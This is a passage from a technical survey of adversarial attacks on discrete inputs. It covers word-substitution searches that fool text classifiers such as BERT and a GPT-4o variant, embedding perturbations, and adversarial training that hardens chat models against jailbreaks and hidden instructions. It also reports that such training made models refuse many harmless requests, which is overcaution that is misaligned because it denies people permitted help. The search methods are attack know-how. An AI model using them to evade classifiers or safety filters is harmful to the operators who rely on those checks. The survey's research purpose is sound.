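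The estimate assumes that the loss keeps rising at the same rate all the way to the new word. Suppose embeddings have two entries, u and v, and the loss is 4u − u² + v. The old word is at (1, 0), where the loss is 3 and the gradient is (2, 1).

| New word's embedding | Step from the old word | Estimated change in loss | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.1) | +0.5 | +0.46 |
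| (2, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | +2.5 | +1.5 |
| (4, 1) | (3, 1) | +7 | −2 |

The estimate is nearly right for the closest word, but it ranks the most distant word first, even though that replacement makes the model less likely to err. An image attack can avoid this problem by taking a short step and computing a new gradient, but a text attack has to move all the way to another word's embedding. Lei and colleagues add that the embeddings of synonyms can be far apart, and that ReLU units make the slope of the loss change abruptly.

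HotFlip reduces the problem by computing a new gradient after each replacement. It also uses beam search, which keeps the b most promising altered texts at each stage instead of only one. For r replacements, this takes about br gradient calculations. Testing every replacement directly would take about br × (number of positions) × (vocabulary size) tests. With b = 10, r = 3 and the 20-word sentence, HotFlip needs about 30 gradient calculations, compared with about 30 million direct tests.

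In HotFlip, Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly changed characters. Their classifier sorted news articles into four topics, and changing "mood" to "mooP" made it move one article from world news to science and technology, with 95% confidence. They allowed a change only if the result was not a word in the vocabulary, which would rule out turning "not" into "now". They changed 4.18% of an article's characters on average.

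HotFlip found far fewer examples when it replaced whole words under strict conditions. The original word and its replacement had to have similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and very common words such as "the" could not be replaced. Ebrahimi and colleagues found only 41 examples with one or two replacements, which was 2% of the test sentences that the model had classified correctly. In one of them, "terrific" replaced "good" in a negative film review. The low rate does not show that the model was robust, since few replacements met the conditions.

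Lei and colleagues measured how much less often an attack succeeds when it relies on the estimate alone. They gave three searches the same lists of replacements and let each change up to 20% of the words in a Yelp review. A search based on the first-order estimate fooled a convolutional network on 9.1% of reviews. A greedy search, which tested replacements on the model and kept the best one each time, succeeded on 45.0%. Their own method reached 55.9% by using the gradient to choose up to five positions at a time, then testing combinations of replacements on the model. The greedy search may have been at a disadvantage because Lei and colleagues left on 5% dropout, which turns off randomly chosen units and adds noise that can hide the effect of a single replacement.

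### Replacing the most important words first

An attacker who can see a model's scores but not its gradients can find influential words by removing them. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, built their method, TextFooler, on this idea:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the score for the correct label falls. Rank the words by this fall, leaving out very common ones.
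2. For the highest-ranked word, list up to 50 close synonyms, and discard those with a different part of speech or too great an effect on a computed measure of the sentence's meaning.
3. Try each remaining synonym on the model. If any of them changes the label, keep the one that preserves the most meaning and stop.
4. Otherwise, keep the synonym that most reduces the score for the correct label, if it reduces it at all, and go to the next word.

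TextFooler never returns to an earlier word. For 20 words with ten synonyms each, it needs at most 20 queries to rank the words and 200 to test replacements. A plain greedy search, which tests every remaining word at each step, needs up to 2,100.

TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5% by replacing 16.7% of the words, using an average of 166 queries. On longer reviews from IMDB, a film website, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6% with 6.1% of the words replaced, or about 13 words in a review of average length.

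The ranking matters most when the number of replacements is limited. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy on the short reviews fell only to 68.3%. When Yoo and colleagues let the search continue through the whole text, the benefit of ranking varied widely. With one strict set of synonyms, a ranked search succeeded on 17.8% of short film reviews and a random-order search on 17.6%. With a larger set, the rates on Yelp reviews were 92.3% and 72.3%.

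Ranking words one at a time can also miss words that matter only together. Suppose a classifier labels a review positive whenever it contains at least one word of praise, and the only such words in a review are "good" and "enjoyable". Deleting either word doesn't change the label because the other remains, so both receive an importance of zero. But replacing both with synonyms that the classifier does not recognise would change the label.

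### Searching with a population

Alzantot and colleagues tried to avoid such dead ends with a genetic algorithm, which improves many altered texts at once. It begins with 60 copies of the original, each with one word replaced. If none of them fools the model, the algorithm combines pairs of texts into new ones, favoring those with a higher score for the wrong label. At each position, the new text takes the word from one parent or the other at random. The algorithm then replaces one more word in each new text and repeats this for up to 20 generations, always keeping the best text so far.

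For example, one parent review of a film may contain "horrific acting" and "terrible plot", and another "terrible acting" and "horrific plot". Their offspring can inherit "horrific" in both places. In a published case, the model changed its label from negative to positive after the algorithm replaced three occurrences of "terrible" and one occurrence each of two other words.

On IMDB reviews, the genetic algorithm succeeded 97% of the time and changed 14.7% of the words on average. A greedy version that made the same kind of replacement but kept no population succeeded 52% of the time and changed 19%. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the genetic algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and changed 23% of the words. Those sentences averaged only nine words, which left fewer possible replacements.

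Jin and colleagues later reported that TextFooler beat this algorithm on IMDB, with 99.7% success and 5.1% of words changed. Yoo and colleagues point out that this comparison does not show which search is better, because the two methods allowed different replacements. They therefore ran several searches over identical sets of replacements. The table shows one of these tests, in which BERT classified short film reviews and the replacements came from HowNet, a database of word meanings.

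| Search | Success rate | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, in order of importance | 53.6% | 58 |
| Plain greedy | 78.6% | 214 |
| Beam search, eight texts kept | 81.2% | 632 |
| Genetic algorithm | 80.0% | 1,670 |
| Particle swarm | 82.4% | 2,039 |

Particle swarm is another population method, in which each text moves towards its own best version so far and the best text in the whole population. The genetic algorithm had a higher success rate than this beam search in only one of 15 tests, although it used more queries in 11. Most of the advantage Alzantot and colleagues found over their greedy version therefore seems to come from the weakness of that version, which chose the word to replace at random.

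### When greedy search has a guarantee

A greedy search is easier to trust if each further replacement helps less than it would have helped earlier. Lei and colleagues define f(S) as the highest score for the wrong label that an attacker can reach by replacing words only at the positions in the set S. The function f is submodular if, for every position i outside Y,

f(X ∪ {i}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {i}) − f(Y) whenever Y contains X

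The score f is submodular if adding position i to a small set of changes raises it at least as much as adding i to a larger set that includes the small one. In that case, choosing m positions greedily achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest rise possible with any m positions.

The proof bounds the gap between the greedy score and the best possible score. Adding all m of the best positions would close the gap. Because a position's gain never grows as others are added, at least one of those m positions would close at least 1/m of the gap by itself. The greedy search picks a position at least as good, so each step closes at least 1/m of the remaining gap. After m steps, at most (1 − 1/m)^m of the original gap remains, which is less than 1/e, or about 37%.

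This guarantee applies to the score, not to the number of words. Suppose the label changes once the score rises by 10, and an attacker can replace three words, with the following effects.

| Words replaced | Rise in score |
|---|---|
| A | 6 |
| B or C | 5 |
| A and B, or A and C | 9 |
| B and C | 10 |
| A, B and C | 12 |

This function is submodular. The greedy search takes A first, then B, and reaches 9, which is 90% of the best result for two words. The label changes only after the search also takes C, so the search reports a smallest change of three words, although the true minimum is two.

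Lei and colleagues give conditions under which f is submodular for two simple kinds of network. A convolutional network applies filters to short windows of words and keeps each filter's highest response. The windows must not overlap, no replacement may lower any filter's response, and the final score must not subtract any response. A recurrent network processes the words in order and updates a stored state at each word. This state must be a single number with positive weights, and the update function must increase more and more slowly as its input grows.

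Ordinary networks do not meet these conditions. Convolutional networks for text normally move the window one word at a time, so the windows overlap. Training usually produces both positive and negative weights, since evidence for one label counts against another. The common update functions tanh and sigmoid have the required shape only for positive inputs, and ReLU does not have it at all. The recurrent network that Lei and colleagues attacked had 512 hidden units instead of the required one.

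The result for convolutional networks also needs a condition that Lei and colleagues do not state. Their proof covers windows of one word and does not extend to longer windows, which they treat as essentially the same. Suppose a filter's response is 0 in one two-word window and 1.5 in another, and replacing either word in the first window adds 1. After one replacement the highest response is still 1.5, but after both it is 2. The second replacement raises the highest response more than the first, although the example meets every stated condition. The network in their experiments used windows of three words.

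The classifier that looks for one word of praise fails in the same way, because the first replacement gains nothing and the second changes the label. Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on transformers such as BERT may still be approximately submodular. In their HowNet test on short film reviews, plain greedy search came within four percentage points of the best method. That result fits the suggestion, but it does not guarantee that greedy search will achieve any fraction of the optimum on a particular text.

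### Attacks that receive only the label

Many commercial services return a label without a score, so an attacker cannot tell whether a replacement has brought the text closer to a different label. The search therefore usually starts from a text that already fools the model and makes it more like the original. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a method of this kind for attackers who can make only a few queries.

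LBA first replaces random words with synonyms until the label changes, then restores as many original words as it can. Next, it repeatedly picks one of the remaining changed positions and proposes another synonym. Before querying the model, it compares the proposal with the current text. It favours positions that have often appeared in successful changes. It also favours texts with fewer changed words, a meaning closer to the original, fewer grammatical errors and more predictable wording. LBA usually queries the model only about proposals that compare well, but it sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. After each success, it again tries to restore original words.

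Guo and colleagues compared LBA with four other label-only attacks on BERT. All five used the same starting procedure and had the same success rates, so the comparison is only about the size and quality of the changes. The table shows the average share of words changed at three query budgets.

| Texts and average length | Query budgets | LBA | Best of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews, 20 words | 50, 100, 150 | 14.0%, 12.4%, 12.1% | 21.6%, 16.2%, 14.4% |
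| News, 43 words | 100, 200, 300 | 14.3%, 13.7%, 12.7% | 25.4%, 18.1%, 14.9% |
| Yelp reviews, 152 words | 200, 400, 600 | 8.2%, 7.3%, 6.6% | 17.2%, 13.7%, 11.3% |
| IMDB reviews, 215 words | 400, 700, 1,000 | 4.2%, 3.9%, 3.7% | 14.1%, 10.0%, 8.8% |

LBA's texts were also more fluent as measured by perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. A lower value means more ordinary wording. At the smallest budget, LBA's short film reviews had an average perplexity of 209 under GPT-2, compared with 304 for the best of the other four methods. At the largest budget, the difference was smaller, with averages of 194 and 208.

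Guo and colleagues criticise greedy methods for narrowing the search too early, but LBA also narrows it, to the positions that are still changed after the random start. If the smallest change includes a word at any other position, LBA cannot find it, however many queries it makes. Guo and colleagues accept this limit because the set of all positions is too large to search well.

### Why the smallest change found is an upper bound

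As with images, a successful search proves that the minimal adversarial distance is no larger than the change it found. This bound can be loose. Each time LBA was given a larger query budget against the same BERT model, it found smaller changes to the same kinds of text. The choice of search can matter even more. In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) attacked BERT on short film reviews, allowing any of a word's 50 nearest neighbours as a replacement, with no further conditions. Nearly every search succeeded, but the share of words changed varied by a factor of four.

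| Search | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, eight texts kept | 100% | 8.9% |
| Plain greedy | 100% | 9.2% |
| Genetic algorithm | 99.6% | 10.3% |
| Greedy, in order of importance | 99.6% | 16.6% |
| Greedy, in random order | 99.6% | 20.2% |
| Random replacements, repeated until the label changes | 98.7% | 37.5% |

A researcher who used only the last method might conclude that BERT could withstand changes to a third of a review. The same caution applies to comparisons between models. With 50 queries per review, LBA changed 19.8% of the words to fool a version of GPT-4o and 14.0% to fool BERT. GPT-4o may be harder to fool, but LBA may also have stopped further from the smallest successful change for GPT-4o than for BERT.

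Some results are certain to be minimal for a given list of replacements. A one-word change always is, because no smaller change exists. LBA found one for a review that called a film "the best espionage picture to come out in weeks", where replacing "best" with "preferable" was enough. For a classifier with two labels, a two-word change found by plain greedy search is also minimal. The first round tests every one-word replacement on the list, so the search only reaches a second round if none of them worked. With three or more words, a smaller combination may exist, as in the example with A, B and C. A search in order of importance does not test every one-word replacement, so even its two-word results may be too large.

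The list of replacement words is another source of error. A word missing from it might have changed the label with fewer replacements. A word on the list might also change the correct answer, and then the result is not an adversarial example and gives no bound. In one test, people gave the original label to only 70.4% of the short film reviews that LBA had altered.

A failed search is even weaker evidence, because an adversarial example may still exist. In the HowNet test, particle swarm fooled BERT on 82.4% of reviews, while the greedy search in order of importance fooled it on 53.6%. The greedy search therefore missed an available adversarial example for at least 28.8% of the reviews. Judged by the greedy search alone, BERT would have seemed robust on 46.4% of the reviews, but the true figure was at most 17.6%.

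A search can also fail because too few replacements are permitted. Berger and colleagues examined a common set of strict conditions, which require a similarity of at least 0.9 between a word and its replacement. Under these conditions, the average word in the vocabulary had only 0.72 permitted replacements, and no search fooled BERT on more than 22.0% of the short film reviews. Even choosing words and replacements at random, in a single pass through the text, succeeded on 11.5%. Without the conditions, greedy search succeeded on every review.

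Such short lists make a complete search possible. If five words in a sentence have three permitted replacements each and the rest have none, there are 4⁵ − 1 = 1,023 altered versions. Testing all of them without success would prove that no combination of the listed replacements changes the model's output, though a single unlisted replacement still might.

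## Can the norm be applied to word embeddings instead?

A norm can measure a change to a word's embedding, because an embedding is a vector of real numbers, but the smallest change that alters a model's output usually doesn't correspond to any text. To find this change, one looks for the shortest vector δ that alters the output when added to the embeddings of a sentence. As with images, δ can be arbitrarily short, and the gradient gives a direction at every point. However, someone who can only send text to a model cannot produce an embedding that lies between two words. Researchers have used embedding perturbations more in training, where they don't have to be turned back into words.

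### The nearest token

The obvious way to turn a perturbed embedding back into text is to round it to the nearest token embedding. Let D be the distance from the original token's embedding to the closest other one. A perturbation δ can change the token only if its length is at least D/2. If δ is shorter, the perturbed point is less than D/2 from the original embedding and, by the triangle inequality, more than D/2 from every other, so it rounds back to the original token.

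Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with embeddings at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 3). The original token is at (0, 0), and the model's label changes when the first coordinate passes 0.4. The smallest perturbation that reaches this boundary is (0.4, 0), with length 0.4. The perturbed point is 0.4 from the original token and 1.6 from the next nearest, so replacing it with its nearest token leaves the text unchanged. The table shows three points past the boundary.

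| Perturbed embedding | Length of δ | Nearest token | Label after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | (0, 0), the original | unchanged |
| (0.5, 1.6) | 1.68 | (0, 3) | unchanged |
| (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | (2, 0) | changed |

All three perturbations change the label before rounding, but only the last one still does afterwards. In the second row the text changes, but the new token is on the original's side of the boundary. Only the token at (2, 0) changes the label, and its distance of 2 is five times the length of the smallest perturbation. If the vocabulary did not contain that token, no replacement would change the label, but the smallest perturbation would still have length 0.4.

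The mismatch gets worse across a sentence, because the norm adds up the changes to all the words, while each word rounds separately. A perturbation that leaves the text unchanged can therefore have a larger norm than one that edits it. For example, if 100 words all have the embedding (0, 0) and each moves by 0.9, the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 9, but every word rounds back to itself. Replacing one word with the token at (2, 0) has a length of only 2.

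The embedding distance is still a lower bound. If no δ within ε changes the output, then no replacement whose embedding lies within ε of the original changes it either. Some certificates for text use this fact. But in the example, a guarantee for any ε below 2 covers no replacements.

### Scale and meaning

The length of δ also depends on the scale of the embeddings, which is arbitrary. In a network whose first layer multiplies the embeddings by weights, a developer could make every embedding ten times longer and those weights ten times smaller without changing the outputs. The smallest perturbation in the example would then grow from 0.4 to 4. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, noticed that training against perturbations of a fixed size could lengthen the embeddings until the perturbations had little effect. They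 prevented this by rescaling the embeddings to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, weighting each word by its frequency.

Rescaling does not make nearby words similar in meaning. Miyato and colleagues listed the nearest neighbours of "good" in a film-review classifier by cosine distance. With ordinary training, "bad" came third, ahead of "excellent", so any neighbourhood of "good" that included "excellent" also included "bad". They explain that the network had first learned to predict words, and "good" and "bad" can describe the same nouns. Nearness between word embeddings partly reflects grammatical role, so a small norm does not guarantee that the label stays the same.

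### How much rounding a perturbation can survive

In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an embedding vector that, when placed before a question, changed the behaviour of a model that writes out intermediate steps before answering. When they replaced the vector with the nearest token, the loss typically returned to its level before training, so the effect was gone. They concluded that the distance to the nearest token is often larger than the error the vector can tolerate.

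To test this, they trained two such vectors separately, e₁ and e₂, and measured the loss at points on the line between them, (1 − α)e₁ + αe₂ for α from 0 to 1. The loss stayed low near both ends, so each vector could move a little without losing its effect. After rounding, the loss was high along the whole line, including at the ends.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to widen the tolerance by adding Gaussian noise to the vector during training. Training still succeeded when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, about ten times that of the numbers in the model's own embeddings, but rounding removed the effect at every noise level. This is probably because rounding moves the vector in one particular direction and, as with images, a vector's resistance to random noise is weak evidence that it will resist such a change.

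They also rounded the vector every 300 steps and resumed training from the result. The loss fell again each time, but it jumped at the next rounding, and the jumps did not shrink. The problem remained when they used ℓ1 or cosine distance to find the nearest token, reduced the number of dimensions first, or trained ten vectors instead of one.

These tests mostly used one model with eight billion parameters. The vector was free to move anywhere, so the tests do not measure the smallest perturbation of an existing word. Rounding did not find a sequence of tokens with the same effect, but the tests do not rule one out.

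An optimised embedding may not work on another model. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) describes an experiment with eight language models, divided into three groups by embedding size. A prefix of 80 vectors trained against one model seemed to have no effect on the others in its group, whereas earlier work had found that text attacks often transfer. Each model learns its own embeddings, so the same vector can have a different position relative to each model's vocabulary.

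### Mixtures of tokens

Another approach keeps the search closer to real tokens. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, replace each token with a probability mixture over the whole vocabulary, a technique known as a continuous relaxation. If πⱼ is the probability of token j and eⱼ its embedding, the model receives the average

e(π) = Σⱼ πⱼeⱼ

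This average changes smoothly with the probabilities, so a gradient method can adjust them. When one token has probability 1, the average is that token's embedding. The method, called GBDA, ends by drawing a real token at each position according to the probabilities.

In the three-token example, a mixture of 75% (0, 0) and 25% (2, 0) gives the point (0.5, 0), which is past the boundary. Choosing the most probable token would restore the original, so the input would no longer be adversarial. Drawing at random gives the token at (2, 0) a quarter of the time, so ten draws have a 94% chance of producing it at least once. If the mixture were 80% (0, 0) and 20% (2, 0), the average would be exactly on the boundary, but a draw could still produce an adversarial token. The model's response to an average therefore does not reliably predict its response to the tokens.

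GBDA reduces this gap with the Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to each token's score, divides the result by a temperature T and applies the softmax function. A lower temperature brings each mixture closer to a single token. Without the noise, T = 0.5 turns probabilities of 75% and 25% into 90% and 10%. During the search, the model therefore mostly receives mixtures dominated by one token, and the dominant token varies from draw to draw.

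Some of the final texts still fail to fool the model, so Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues drew up to 100 texts for each input and stopped at the first success. BERT's accuracy fell from 95.1% to 2.5% on news articles and from 93.0% to 3.0% on IMDB reviews. Because one success in up to 100 draws was enough, these results do not show that a typical draw works.

Rounding can also fail when the tokens become text. GBDA once chose the pieces "jui" and "cy", which spell "juicy", but the tokenizer splits that word into "juic" and "y". About 2% of tokens changed this way. The altered texts generally still fooled the model, and the accuracy figures already include these changes.

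GBDA penalizes unlikely wording and low computed similarity to the original instead of limiting the norm of the embedding change. These penalties don't always preserve the correct label. In one published example, a model judges how two sentences are related. One says that pesticide levels should not exceed official limits where these exist, and the other originally said that there is "no assigned value" for the maximum. GBDA replaced "no" with "varying", and the model, arguably correctly, stopped calling the pair a contradiction.

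Other methods follow the same sequence. *Knowing When to Stop* (2019) had already optimised a distribution over tokens and then drawn real ones. *A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models* (2023) applies the idea to translation and draws repeatedly until a text damages the translation more. A survey, *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), describes a method called DART that avoids rounding word by word. DART moves the embedding of a text within a fixed radius and then decodes the result into natural language. The output is always text, but the radius applies before decoding and does not directly limit how different the new text is.

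### Perturbations as a training method

Rounding doesn't matter if the perturbation only has to improve training. Miyato and colleagues introduced embedding perturbations for this purpose. Let s be the embeddings of a text joined end to end, y the correct label, and g the gradient of log p(y | s) with respect to s. The perturbation is

r = −εg / ‖g‖₂

The perturbation r is a step of length ε in the direction that most quickly reduces the probability of the correct label. The network then learns to give the correct label for both the original embeddings s and the perturbed embeddings s + r. A variant called virtual adversarial training needs no labels. It trains the network to keep its output stable under the perturbation that changes that output most.

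Miyato and colleagues said they did not intend the method as a defence, because a perturbed embedding "does not map to any word". A rough calculation shows how far their perturbations were from replacing one word with another. A limit of ε = 5 worked well on IMDB reviews, which averaged 239 words. Spread evenly across a review of that length, the perturbation is 5/√239, or about 0.3 per word. Their rescaled embeddings had 256 entries with a variance of 1, so a typical length was √256 = 16. At that length, "great" and its nearest neighbour after adversarial training were about 9 apart, so a perturbation would have to move "great" by about 4.5 to bring it halfway to that neighbour.

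Training with these small steps still improved accuracy on ordinary text. The error rate on IMDB fell from 7.39% to 6.21%, compared with 7.20% when random perturbations replaced the adversarial ones. Virtual adversarial training, which also used unlabelled reviews, reduced it to 5.91%. On a set of very short film reviews, however, the virtual method raised the error rate from 17.9% to 19.1%. Training also changed the distances between word embeddings. "Bad" fell from third to 19th among the neighbours of "good", and the cosine distance between them rose from 0.361 to 0.463.

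Researchers later used embedding perturbations as a defence after all, to make chat models refuse harmful requests more reliably. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, give the usual form of this training. For a harmful request x and an unwanted answer y, it solves

maximise log p(y | E(x) + δ) subject to ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε for every token i

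where E(x) is the sequence of embeddings. The model then learns to prefer a safe answer despite the perturbation, while training on ordinary requests preserves its usefulness.

Perturbing word embeddings is attractive because it takes relatively little compute. *MIXAT* (2025) estimates that training Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on embedding perturbations took about 13 GPU-hours. A method that searches for adversarial tokens during training took 128.

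*MIXAT* also compares the results of different kinds of training. Continuous training perturbs the embeddings of the original request, while discrete training uses reworded requests. The paper's own method, MixAT, rewords half the requests and adds an embedding perturbation to every request, so for the reworded half, the permitted region is centred on the reworded text. The table shows the share of 40 harmful requests for which at least one of several attacks succeeded.

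| Model | No adversarial training | Continuous | Discrete | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100% | 67.5% | 77.5% | 15.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 90.0% | 82.5% | 70.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 92.5% | 85.0% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 82.5% | 100% | 7.5% |

The paper's text gives 12.5% instead of 15.0% for the mixed method on Zephyr-7B, a difference of one request out of 40. Training on both continuous and discrete examples without combining them in one input gave 22.5% on Zephyr-7B and 37.5% on Llama3-8B. Most of the improvement on Zephyr-7B therefore came from using both kinds of example, and combining them accounted for the rest, about three requests.

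The two kinds of training complement each other because each works better against a different attack. On Zephyr-7B, continuous training reduced the success rate of an attack that optimises individual tokens from 85.0% to 12.5%, but it reduced the success rate of an attack that repeatedly rewrites the whole request only from 97.5% to 55.0%. After discrete training, the token attack succeeded 55.0% of the time and the rewriting attack 15.0%. A rewritten request can differ from the original in almost every token and in length, so a small region around the original embeddings is unlikely to include it.

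The training that produced this improvement also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Of 250 harmless requests designed to detect excessive refusals, Qwen2.5-14B answered 99.2% before training, 71.6% after discrete training, 52.4% after continuous training and 40.4% after mixed training. The trained models had become less sensitive to differences that should have changed their answer, much like the classifiers that Chen, Ji and Evans trained on synonyms.

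### Does robustness carry over to text?

Fu and Wang offer a theoretical reason why it might. They studied simplified transformers that learn a linear rule from examples in their input. For models trained on embedding perturbations, they proved an upper limit on the error when an attacker changes the original inputs, and this limit falls as the training radius ε grows. However, both the inputs and the attacker's changes in the proof are vectors of real numbers, so the proof does not cover the step from an embedding to a discrete token.

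Experiments with real edits show a partial benefit. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tested retrievers, which find passages relevant to a query; rerankers, which sort those passages; and reward models, which score a language model's answers. Each attack edited a bad text to make it outscore the good ones. The table gives the average number of edits needed, counting attacks that failed after 512 edits as 512.

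| Model | Edits | Ordinary training | Trained on embedding perturbations | Trained on the same kind of edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Simple character and word edits | 62.7 | 80.2 | 161 |
| Retriever | Gradient-guided token swaps | 16.2 | 17.4 | 18.4 |
| Reranker | Simple character and word edits | 122 | 168 | 270 |
| Reranker | Gradient-guided token swaps | 61.8 | 76.2 | 178 |
| Reward model | Simple character and word edits | 97.9 | 148 | 256 |
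| Reward model | Gradient-guided token swaps | 93.8 | 123 | 258 |

Embedding training made every attack in the table harder, but training on the same kind of edit as the attack always helped more. Embedding training has the advantage of not requiring a choice of edit in advance. On the retriever, it protected against simple edits better than training on token swaps, at 80.2 edits compared with 66.4. It also slightly improved the ordinary performance of the retriever and reranker, in line with the results of Miyato and colleagues.

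Training on perturbed embeddings did little against inserted text. Adding an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage raised the reranker's score in 21.1% of cases after ordinary training and 20.1% after embedding training. Training on inserted sentences reduced this to 0.2%. Embedding perturbations change the vectors of existing tokens without adding new tokens, so embedding training includes no examples of insertion.

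Chen, Peng and colleagues (*SecPO*, October 2026) found no benefit from adding optimised vectors to ordinary text when training Llama-3.1-8B to ignore instructions hidden in the documents it reads. Training on fixed text examples cut the success rate of hidden instructions from 98.1% to 1.8%. Adding ten optimised vectors to the examples gave rates of 2.2% to 7.0% across six set-ups, which varied the vectors' position and the number of optimisation steps. More steps improved security but could damage the model. In one set-up with a rate of 2.2%, the score on a general knowledge and reasoning test was 25.9%, compared with 46.7% after training on fixed text.

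The hidden instructions in that test also followed fixed templates, which may favour training on fixed text. Still, the extra vectors did not help against edits a real attacker could make, and the team used text attacks for the rest of its experiments.

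## What measures of change have replaced the norm for text and other discrete inputs?

Researchers have replaced the norm with distance functions chosen for each kind of input. For DNA sequences and graphs, an exact rule determines which changes preserve the relevant content. Text has no such rule, so researchers combine several limits, typically on the replacement words, the share of words changed, a computed similarity score and the fluency of the result. The similarity score usually comes from a second language model, and a search for adversarial examples can exploit that model's mistakes.

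### A general definition

Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, proposed one definition for all discrete inputs. An altered input x′ is adversarial if

f(x′) = y′ and d(x, x′) ≤ γ

where f is the classifier, y′ is a wrong label, d is a distance function that the researcher chooses, and γ is the limit. The function d can return several numbers, each with its own limit, and γ is then a list of limits. If d is the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm of x′ − x, the definition is the usual fixed-budget one for images. (Kuleshov and colleagues write "<" instead of "≤", but some of their experiments set γ to zero, and no distance is below zero.)

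The method for every kind of input is a plain greedy search that stops when the wrong label is likely enough or half the symbols have changed. Only d and the list of permitted replacements differ between DNA, graphs and text.

### Exact equivalence in DNA

A DNA sequence is built from four types of nucleotides, written A, C, G and T. Cells read a gene in groups of three nucleotides, called codons, and most codons specify one of the 20 amino acids that make up proteins. Several codons can specify the same amino acid. For example, GCT and GCC both specify alanine, so replacing one with the other leaves the protein unchanged. Replacing GAT with GAA changes the amino acid, but the edit distance is 1 in both cases.

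Kuleshov and colleagues set the distance d to zero if two sequences differ only by synonymous codons and to infinity otherwise, with γ = 0. Two sequences can therefore differ in dozens of places and still have a distance of zero. The team trained classifiers to distinguish mouse exons (segments of genes) from copies in which half the nucleotides were random. The table shows the accuracy of three classifiers before and after the attack. The LSTM is a recurrent network, and naive Bayes is a simple method that adds up the evidence from each short pattern in the sequence.

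| Classifier | Original accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Nucleotides replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 94.6% | 8.9% | 9–10% |
| Convolutional network | 90.8% | 8.0% | 9–10% |
| Naive Bayes | 88.5% | 8.7% | about 5% |

Training the LSTM on perturbed embeddings, the method of Miyato and colleagues, raised its accuracy under attack from 8.9% to 33.9% without reducing its ordinary accuracy. As with text, robustness to small changes in the embeddings gave only partial robustness to real replacements.

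The rule guarantees that the protein stays the same, but an exact rule keeps the correct label unchanged only if the label depends solely on what the rule preserves. Species differ in how often they use each synonymous codon, so the choice of codons is evidence about whether a sequence comes from a mouse. Replacing a tenth of the nucleotides under this rule never changes the correct answer to "does this sequence encode the same protein?", but it could weaken the case for answering "yes" to "does this look like a mouse gene?"

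### Exact equivalence in graphs

A graph is a set of nodes, some of which are joined by edges. Software usually stores it as an adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge. The matrix depends on how the nodes are numbered, but the graph does not. Suppose three nodes form a chain, with edges 1–2 and 2–3. Swapping the numbers 1 and 2 changes four of the matrix's nine entries, though the graph is still the same chain. Joining the two ends of the original chain makes it a triangle and changes only two entries. Because ℓ0 counts changed entries, it treats adding the edge as a smaller change than renumbering the nodes, even though only the added edge changes the graph.

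Kuleshov and colleagues therefore set d to zero for any renumbering of the same graph and to infinity for anything else. They tested graph networks on three public collections of molecular graphs, which averaged about 30 to 40 nodes per graph. The attack moved about 15% of the rows in each matrix.

| | ENZYMES | PROTEINS | NCI1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 40.6% | 65.4% | 68.9% |
| Accuracy under attack | 11.9% | 30.1% | 21.2% |

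These are clear errors, because a graph's correct label cannot depend on how its nodes are numbered. A network can avoid them by treating all nodes alike and averaging over them before assigning a label, which gives the same answer for every numbering. The drop in accuracy implies that the tested networks' output depended on the order of the nodes.

An exact rule allows a developer to remove a whole class of adversarial examples by design. For DNA, the developer could translate each sequence into amino acids before classifying it, though this would discard any real evidence in the choice of codons.

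### Programs that must still work

Computer programs also have an exact standard of sameness, since two programs are equivalent if they behave identically on every input. Renaming a variable throughout a program preserves its behaviour, while changing one "<" to ">" may not. But no procedure can decide whether any two arbitrary programs are equivalent, so researchers run tests instead. A function that doubles a number and one that squares it give the same results for 0 and 2, so a test on those two inputs would miss the difference.

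Pierazzi and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four conditions for realistic adversarial examples in fields such as malware detection:

- The attacker can make only a specified set of changes to the program.
- The altered program passes a set of automated tests of its behaviour.
- A person who inspects the program finds it plausible.
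- Automatic processing before classification does not undo the change.

Pierazzi and colleagues acknowledge that plausibility is more subjective than equivalence of behaviour.

None of these conditions involves a norm. Many malware detectors convert each program into a vector of features, and a norm can measure a change to that vector, but the changed vector may not correspond to any program. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) names three obstacles to turning an altered vector back into malware: the conversion from program to features has no inverse, the program must keep working, and a real edit usually alters other features as well. The problem resembles rounding a perturbed embedding to a token. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) notes that restricting the changes to plausible combinations of features captures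 some dependencies between features but cannot guarantee that a matching program exists.

### Why text has no exact rule

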